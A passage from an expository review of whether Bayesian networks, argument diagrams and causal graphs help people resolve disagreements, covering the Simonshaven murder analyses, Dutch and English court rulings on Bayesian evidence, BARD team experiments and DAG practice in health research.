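In the remaining analysis, Christian Dahlman multiplied likelihood ratios without a network. Dahlman grouped pieces of evidence that seemed to depend on one another and gave each group a single ratio. The result fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dahlman had helped develop the later method for setting the starting probability from the number of people present, but did not use it here. Prakken and colleagues note that using it might well have raised the result above Dahlman's own threshold.

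The analysts also disagreed about which possibilities to include. Dahlman considered a scenario in which another criminal attacked Ed because of his criminal activities. Prakken thought this too implausible to include, and Fenton and colleagues left it out because the defence had not proposed it. None of the methods can show whether the scenario should be included.

### What the analysts' critics said

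Ronald Meester, a mathematician who has worked on criminal cases as an expert in probability, argued in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2019) that many of the numbers in both Bayesian analyses had no proper basis. When Dahlman estimated that one group of evidence was five times as likely if Ed was guilty as if he was innocent, Meester asked why the figure was not 2 or 25. These choices have a large combined effect, since six ratios of 5 multiply the odds by 15,625 and six ratios of 2 multiply them by only 64.

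Meester thought that two teams working independently would draw vastly different networks of the same case. Dahlman's unpublished network looked very different from the one by Fenton and colleagues. That group's own first drafts had been fairly similar to one another, but they all used the same building blocks. The sensitivity test doesn't answer Meester's objection, because it changes the numbers in one network but not its arrows.

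Meester also found a technical problem. The network has separate variables for "defendant killed her" and "man in bushes killed her", and exactly one of them should be true. Suppose a network gives Ed a 1% chance of being the killer and the other man a 10% chance, independently. If we tell the software that exactly one of them did it, Ed's chance rises to 8% before we have added any evidence. Fenton and colleagues told Meester that they had used a simple correction, which they knew was not exact, and that they thought the error was small, but he could not check this.

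A later paper by Neil, Fenton and two colleagues, *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, gives the prosecution and defence separate models instead of forcing both accounts into one network. It then compares the models, which can have different variables if necessary. Meester replied that this requires another subjective choice, the starting probability of each model.

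Di Bello argued that the methods without numbers had a different weakness, because neither Prakken nor van Koppen and Mackor had a clear account of reasonable doubt. The defence didn't need to show that Perry probably killed Jenny, only that this was plausible enough to create a reasonable doubt. Choosing the better story isn't enough, because the prosecution's story can be better while the defence's is still plausible. Prakken's standard may be too strict, since almost any body of evidence leaves some way of defeating the argument for guilt. Counting only the plausible ways of defeating it would assume an understanding of reasonable doubt, which is what needs explaining.

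A probability of guilt gives degrees of support, which these methods lack, but people still have to choose the threshold. The analyses show what different conclusions about Ed's guilt depend on, though they give no sign that the researchers came to agree about it. Both Prakken's list of issues and the sensitivity test on the network point to the quality of the police investigation.

### Two experts before the Dutch courts

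Prakken (2018), in *A new use case for argumentation support tools*, describes two real disputes over Bayesian reports. In both, the prosecution's expert was Alkemade, a climate physicist, and the court appointed Prakken to assess the reports. Prakken was therefore one of the two disputants, and he acknowledged that this might have affected his account. Alkemade multiplied likelihood ratios as if the pieces of evidence were independent, an approach known as naive Bayes, and did not use a network.

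In the first case, courts had convicted three men and three women of killing a woman in a restaurant in Breda in 1993, and the Dutch Supreme Court later reopened the case. Alkemade put the probability that at least one of the six was involved at 99.7%. The second case concerned a series of fires in the small town of Oosterland in 2013. Alkemade calculated a probability of at least 99.8% that the suspect was involved in several of them.

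Prakken gives the most space in his account to whether Alkemade was an expert on the matters in dispute, a question no one could settle with a Bayesian network. Alkemade had taught Bayesian reasoning to judges and prosecutors. Prakken objected that knowing the mathematics doesn't make someone an expert on confessions, bloodstains or arson. He also argued that the method was unreliable because different analysts would probably reach different results.

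Other arguments were about structure. Alkemade had used specific pieces of evidence to set the starting odds, then multiplied in further evidence, assuming without giving reasons that it was independent of them. This can count the same information twice, as in the example of the two witnesses.

They also argued about particular numbers. Two of the accused women in Breda worked in a snack bar next door to the restaurant. Alkemade put the probability of this, together with their links to other suspects, at 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 if all six were innocent, and at 1 if the group was guilty, because one of the women had supposedly lured the victim there. Prakken pointed out that a woman who worked elsewhere could also have lured the victim. If the probability given guilt were only 10%, for example, a likelihood ratio of 500 would fall to 50.

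In the Oosterland case, Alkemade assumed that the suspect had 200 possible best friends in the town, and so estimated a 1 in 200 chance that the suspect would be best friends with a suspect in a related case if both were innocent. Prakken replied that a friendship between them was more likely than that, even if they were innocent, because both were outsiders with similar lifestyles.

Some of the disputes were about logic. Alkemade estimated that fifteen unrelated fires in six months had at most a one in a million chance of happening in a town like Oosterland, and concluded that the fires must be related. Prakken identified this as the prosecutor's fallacy. If the fires were just as unlikely assuming they were related, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and they would provide no evidence either way. A valid argument would also need estimates of how likely the fires were if they were related and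 how likely a connection was beforehand.

The two experts came to agree on a few points. In the Breda case, Prakken first claimed that one of Alkemade's probabilities didn't follow from the others, but admitted after some discussion that it did. In the Oosterland case, Alkemade admitted that he had no expertise in the relevant kinds of evidence, and said that his report was valuable for showing the court which questions to answer, not for providing a reliable final probability. Prakken replied that even choosing the questions requires such expertise. They still disagreed about the value of the reports, and Alkemade never answered the criticism that the method was unreliable.

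The court in the Breda case accepted Alkemade as an expert but ruled that the method was unreliable for complex criminal cases. It set aside the report's conclusions and convicted all six on other grounds. The Oosterland court also disregarded the report, citing Prakken's criticism. It convicted the suspect of seven fires and acquitted him of nine.

### Why courts have refused

English judges had objected to this kind of reasoning much earlier. In *R v Adams* (1996), the prosecution relied on a DNA match, but the victim had not picked Adams out of an identity parade and his girlfriend had given him an alibi. A statistician for the defence showed the jurors how to combine all this evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating odds. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly explained how jurors could weigh the evidence without the theorem. It also thought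 the method would burden juries with needless theory and distract them from their task. A second jury convicted Adams, and a further appeal failed.

Meester reported in 2019 that experts had submitted Bayesian calculations covering a whole case to Dutch courts at least five times in recent years, and that the courts had dismissed every one. Dutch courts have no juries, so the worry about confusing jurors can't explain the dismissals. One court accepted that the method might help find the truth, but held that probability theory could not answer the final question of guilt. Another doubted that anyone could find reliable numbers, and warned that numbers give an impression of objectivity.

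The second court also questioned whether degrees of belief have to follow the rules of probability, and Meester agreed that they might not have to. Suppose a car with two people in it causes an accident, and there is no evidence of who was driving. Someone may have equally little reason to believe that either person was the driver. Probabilities can't represent this directly, because a low probability for one person requires a high probability for the other.

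These written refusals apply to calculations about whole cases, not to all uses of probability in court. Meester supports calculations about DNA, where the numbers come from data, and uses Bayesian reasoning in casework mainly to help judges with the logic. He feared that repeated rejection of ambitious reports would discredit these modest uses, and saw the first signs of this in the Netherlands. It is unclear whether courts have become more receptive since 2019.

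### The case for writing the assumptions down

Fenton and colleagues reply that judges and jurors have to make subjective judgements anyway. A network replaces their unstated judgements with numbers that are "openly subject to test and challenge". Dahlman defends the use of numbers similarly. Prakken's description of the appeal court's judgment in the Simonshaven case lends this reply some support. The court discussed the evidence at length, listed its conclusions, and then stated without further reasoning that they proved the charge. Readers can dispute the network's figure of 50% for the chance that the police had missed an attacker, but they can't tell from the judgment how likely the court thought this was.

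Meester, too, accepts that the graph helps people assess how pieces of evidence depend on one another. He adds that a network ensures that the probabilities are consistent. Without one, an analyst might estimate that an event has a 20% chance overall, but an 80% chance if a second event happens and 50% if it doesn't. These estimates contradict each other, because the overall chance has to lie between 50% and 80%.

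The reply is a better argument against using ordinary prose than against using other diagrams, since Prakken's analysis also exposed the weak points of the case, without invented numbers. A network also doesn't show why its builders chose 50% rather than 8%. *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation* notes that documenting such choices and the conflicting reasons behind them has received little attention, although legal experts need this documentation to understand and accept a network. Prakken proposed software that would let a user click on any part of a network and read the arguments for and against it.

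## Experiments on groups that reason with diagrams

Nobody knows how the disputes over shutdown, birth weight or the Simonshaven case would have gone without diagrams. Experiments can compare people who use diagrams with similar people who don't. But the experiments measure different outcomes, and a gain in accuracy, agreement or understanding of the other side doesn't always come with gains in the other two.

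Suppose the right answer to a question is 70%, and two people say 30% and 50%. If both settle on 30%, they agree completely, but their average error rises from 30 points to 40. If they move to 65% and 95%, their average error falls to 15 points, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30. They might also come to understand each other's reasons without changing their answers. In the 2023 study of AI risk, worried researchers and sceptics could summarise each other's arguments accurately, but their forecasts barely changed.

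### Teams that build a network together

BARD is a web-based system in which a small team builds a Bayesian network and writes a report explaining its conclusions. Nicholson and Korb (2020) explain in *BARD* that earlier software required a lot of training and did not support building networks in groups. BARD combines the networks with the Delphi method, in which people give their views anonymously, see what others think and revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop powerful or dogmatic members from dominating. The research agency of the US intelligence services funded the project to help analysts avoid common reasoning errors.

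A team starts by studying the problem, then chooses variables, draws arrows, enters probabilities, tests the network on particular scenarios and writes its report. At each step, members must work alone and publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They can then discuss the attempts, revise them and go back to earlier steps. One member acts as facilitator and submits the team's report.

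*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the system by randomly assigning 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 people to work alone. Those working alone used Google's office software and had some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, everyone worked on the same three problems. The first was a fairly simple exercise about smoking and cancer. The other two each had a second part that involved a kind of reasoning people find difficult.

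The difficulty in "Kernel Error" is explaining away, where learning that one cause was present makes another less likely, as with the bell that rings if either of two coins lands heads. People often get this adjustment wrong. The difficulty in "Cyberattack" is evidence from sources that aren't independent, as when one witness has heard another's statement.

Markers awarded points for correct probabilities and for specific observations in the explanation, such as noting that one source was more reliable than another. The researchers compared teams' and individuals' scores using Glass' Δ, the teams' average minus the individuals' average, divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

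| Problem | Points available | Individuals' average | Teams' average | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 (both parts) |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 (both parts) |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | |

These are very large effects, although even the teams earned only about 40% of the available points. The teams' advantage grew when Kernel Error introduced explaining away, but it did not grow similarly in Cyberattack. The markers could sometimes tell from the layout which reports came from BARD. To check for bias, the researchers disguised some reports to look like the other group's, and found no sign that this affected the marks.

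About half the participants in each group left before the end. If the weaker ones were more likely to leave, the remaining participants would have been better than average in both groups. Korb and colleagues doubted that this explained the teams' advantage, partly because a weak participant should affect a team's report less than a report they write alone. The funding agency had planned a larger trial of BARD and three other systems, but the trial ended early without useful results because so many of its mostly unpaid volunteers left.

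### How much the diagram contributed

Besides a diagram, the BARD teams had colleagues, different training and a template for their reports. No teams worked without the diagram, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from it.

A rough calculation shows how much working in a group might matter. If five people work alone and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. About five people were active in each BARD team, so a team of that size with no diagram could achieve a Glass' Δ of about 1.2 just by submitting its best member's report, if it could identify that report. This is most of the effect in Cyberattack and about half of the effect in Kernel Error.

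In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) tested people working alone instead of in groups. They gave 29 people a version of BARD for individuals, and another 30 a blank Word document and general advice on reasoning. Participants worked in a laboratory for two days, with up to two and a half hours for each of three problems, including Kernel Error and Cyberattack.

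| | Without the software | With the software | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 32% | 48% | 0.85 |
| Points for explicit questions only | 20% | 48% | 1.62 |

The software therefore helped people with the explicit questions more than it helped them explain their reasoning. This is better evidence for the diagram than the team experiment, but the groups still differed in training, since people with the software had three and a half hours and the others had one and a half. The researchers also assigned people by the dates they had signed up for, which is less reliable than random assignment.

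The average effect of the networks was about twice as large for teams as for individuals using the same software, mainly because the teams' comparison group did much worse. It earned 17% of the points, compared with 32% for the individuals' comparison group in the laboratory. With the software, teams earned 41% and individuals earned 48%. Korb and colleagues suggested that the larger effect showed teamwork adding to the benefit of the networks, but the laboratory participants could win bonuses of up to £250 for good work, and one of the three problems was different.

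Fergus Bolger and colleagues tested the group's contribution more directly. People who had used BARD chose variables and arrows for a problem, then saw graphs presented as their teammates' and revised their own. Their revised graphs were closer to the correct one, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. The researchers had selected the supposed teammates' graphs in advance from those of earlier participants. The experiment shows that seeing other people's graphs can help a person improve their own, but not that a real team would agree.

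### Correct answers and agreement

All the BARD problems had correct answers, and the team experiment gave participants the probabilities they needed. Korb and colleagues compared a Bayesian network to a calculator, which helps people combine numbers correctly but can't check whether they have entered the right ones. Two people with the same numbers should get the same answer, but if they disagree about the numbers, as Carlsmith's reviewers did, calculating correctly won't resolve their disagreement.

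The experiment also didn't measure agreement. The markers scored one report per team, and that report could be chosen without every member's approval. For about a fifth of the team reports, the facilitator submitted nothing, so the software chose one. It picked the report with the highest average rating from members, or the longest report if none had at least two ratings.

A study of drug trial data shows that people who get similar answers from different graphs can still be wrong, so their agreement doesn't confirm the answer. Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, drew several DAGs of how taking a placebo regularly affects the risk of death. They chose this question because researchers are confident of the true effect. When they adjusted only for information from the start of the trial,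 the sets of variables implied by the different graphs gave similar, biased estimates. The choice of graph mattered more when they also adjusted for changes during the trial.

### Argument diagrams in a philosophy seminar

Teachers have used a simpler kind of diagram, the argument diagram, to help students understand an argument rather than calculate its conclusion. It is a tree with the conclusion at the top, reasons and objections below it, and no probabilities. Claims that support the conclusion only when combined go in one group, while independent reasons have separate branches.

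*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is a study of a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students drew such diagrams of arguments from philosophy papers. The students worked in groups of two or three in class and spent about five and a half hours a week on further exercises, with detailed feedback from instructors. The researchers compared 105 seminar students with 56 others, many of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but couldn't get one.

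At the beginning and end of the semester, both groups took logical reasoning tests from the entrance exam for American law schools. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the seminar raised scores by about 1.5 questions.

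They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a lecture course that had set the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote them scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher overall. The grader scored structure, accuracy, and how well students understood the arguments. The difference was largest for understanding, at 0.97 standard deviations.

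This is the most relevant evidence on whether diagrams help people understand a view they may reject. But Cullen and colleagues did not ask students whether they accepted the arguments, or measure whether students who disagreed moved closer to agreement. They couldn't assign students at random, and the comparison group did not take an equally intensive course in analysing arguments without diagrams. They acknowledged that they could not say how much of the improvement came from the diagrams, and had begun laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with matching prose explanations. Some earlier studies of argument diagrams found similar gains on a different, less reliable test, but only slight gains on the law school questions.

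### Graphs in published health research

A graph might help researchers locate a disagreement, but they have to publish it first. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using DAGs. Only 144 made a DAG available, usually in an online supplement. The reviewers examined the largest DAG from each of those 144.

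The typical DAG had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so a DAG of this size omits 37 possible arrows, and each omission is an assumption. Only eight of the 144 articles cited evidence for any of their arrows, and none reported checking whether its DAG was consistent with the data. The review does not count how many articles justified the arrows they left out. Tennant and colleagues recommended that researchers generally draw an arrow between any two variables unless they have a good reason to omit it.

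The reviewers also found the graphs hard to read. On their first attempt, they miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of the 144 DAGs (39%), and they made more mistakes on larger graphs. This complicates their recommendation, because a graph with more arrows contains fewer unsupported assumptions but is harder for a critic to check.

Practice in the most prestigious journals is little better. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 DAGs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Fifty of them appeared in articles that mentioned no evidence for the arrows. Only three of the DAGs showed a collider, although colliders are a main reason for using a graph to choose what to adjust for.

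In 39 of the 72 cases, the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than their own graph implied. Some lacked data on a confounder they had drawn. Others adjusted for variables that were not confounders in the graph, or were not in it. A critic who persuaded these researchers to redraw an arrow might not have changed their analysis. Deng and Du did not examine whether the inconsistencies affected the studies' results.

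### Whether people draw the same graph

Comparing graphs that two experts drew separately of the same question could show where they disagree. However, no published study appears to have measured how closely such graphs match. The scoping review *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* notes that there is little information even on how to consult experts when drawing a causal graph.

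Existing methods mostly aim to combine experts' views. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a procedure in which experts draft a graph, refine it and comment on graphs that the research team has drawn from the literature. The team then reconciles the proposals, and may keep several graphs if the experts can't reach consensus. *Building causal models in pain research* adapts this procedure to chronic pain. It starts with three graphs, one based on published studies, one on researchers' views and one on the views of people who live with pain, and combines them at the end. Researchers could measure how much the graphs differ before that final step.

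The closest available measurement involves coders, who turn other people's statements into graphs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports that when one coder drew an arrow between two factors, a second coder drew it too 77% of the time. The two drew exactly the same graph only 51% of the time. If a graph had 29 arrows and the second coder had an independent 77% chance of matching each one, they would reproduce all 29 about once in 2,000 attempts. Experts might agree more or less often than coders, since they would be drawing their own beliefs instead of interpreting someone else's words. The review adds that people may not interpret their own drawings as an analyst would, so two people could draw identical graphs and mean different things by them.

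Comparing graphs is also difficult if people use different names for the same variable. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (Liu, Yang and Jalali, 2025) tested nine measures of similarity on 2,000 graphs generated by a language model. Four compare the names of variables and five compare the structure of the graphs. Each measure captured a different aspect of similarity, so the researchers recommended using several together. They also noted that AI tools, like people, produce inconsistent graphs of the same problem, even when someone runs the same tool twice.

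*Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) had several language models debate which events caused which, with each model assigned a specialty such as the timing of events or their preconditions. All of them were more accurate after the debate, and the specialist in timing improved the most. The researchers also measured how often the specialists disagreed. The models were debating what the graph should contain, so the improvement shows the value of debate rather than the value of having a graph.

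### The missing comparison

Some researchers expect graphs to reduce disagreement between people who analyse the same data. *Let's DAG in* discusses a project in which 174 teams analysed the same two datasets and reached strikingly different results, some in opposite directions. One of the main reasons was that the teams had included different variables in their models. *Let's DAG in* argues that drawing a DAG first would help, and that it would also show reviewers whether they disagree with a study's assumptions or have found a mistake in its statistics. To test this, someone could ask a random half of the teams to draw a DAG before they start, and then compare how much the results vary in each half.

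Researchers on group decisions use "hidden profile" tasks, which could separate the effect of a diagram from the effect of working in a group. Each group member has different information, and the group can find the best option only if members share what they know. McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, used such a task to study causal loop diagrams, which resemble causal graphs but allow loops. They noted that few controlled studies in their field had tested whether these diagrams improve people's decisions.

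None of these experiments involved alignment researchers. A direct test would randomly assign pairs of researchers who disagree about a question such as reward-seeking either to draw a graph together or to talk for the same amount of time without one. Each person would make forecasts before and after, including some that the experimenters could check within months, and would summarize their partner's view for the partner to grade. The experiment could then measure accuracy, agreement and understanding separately.
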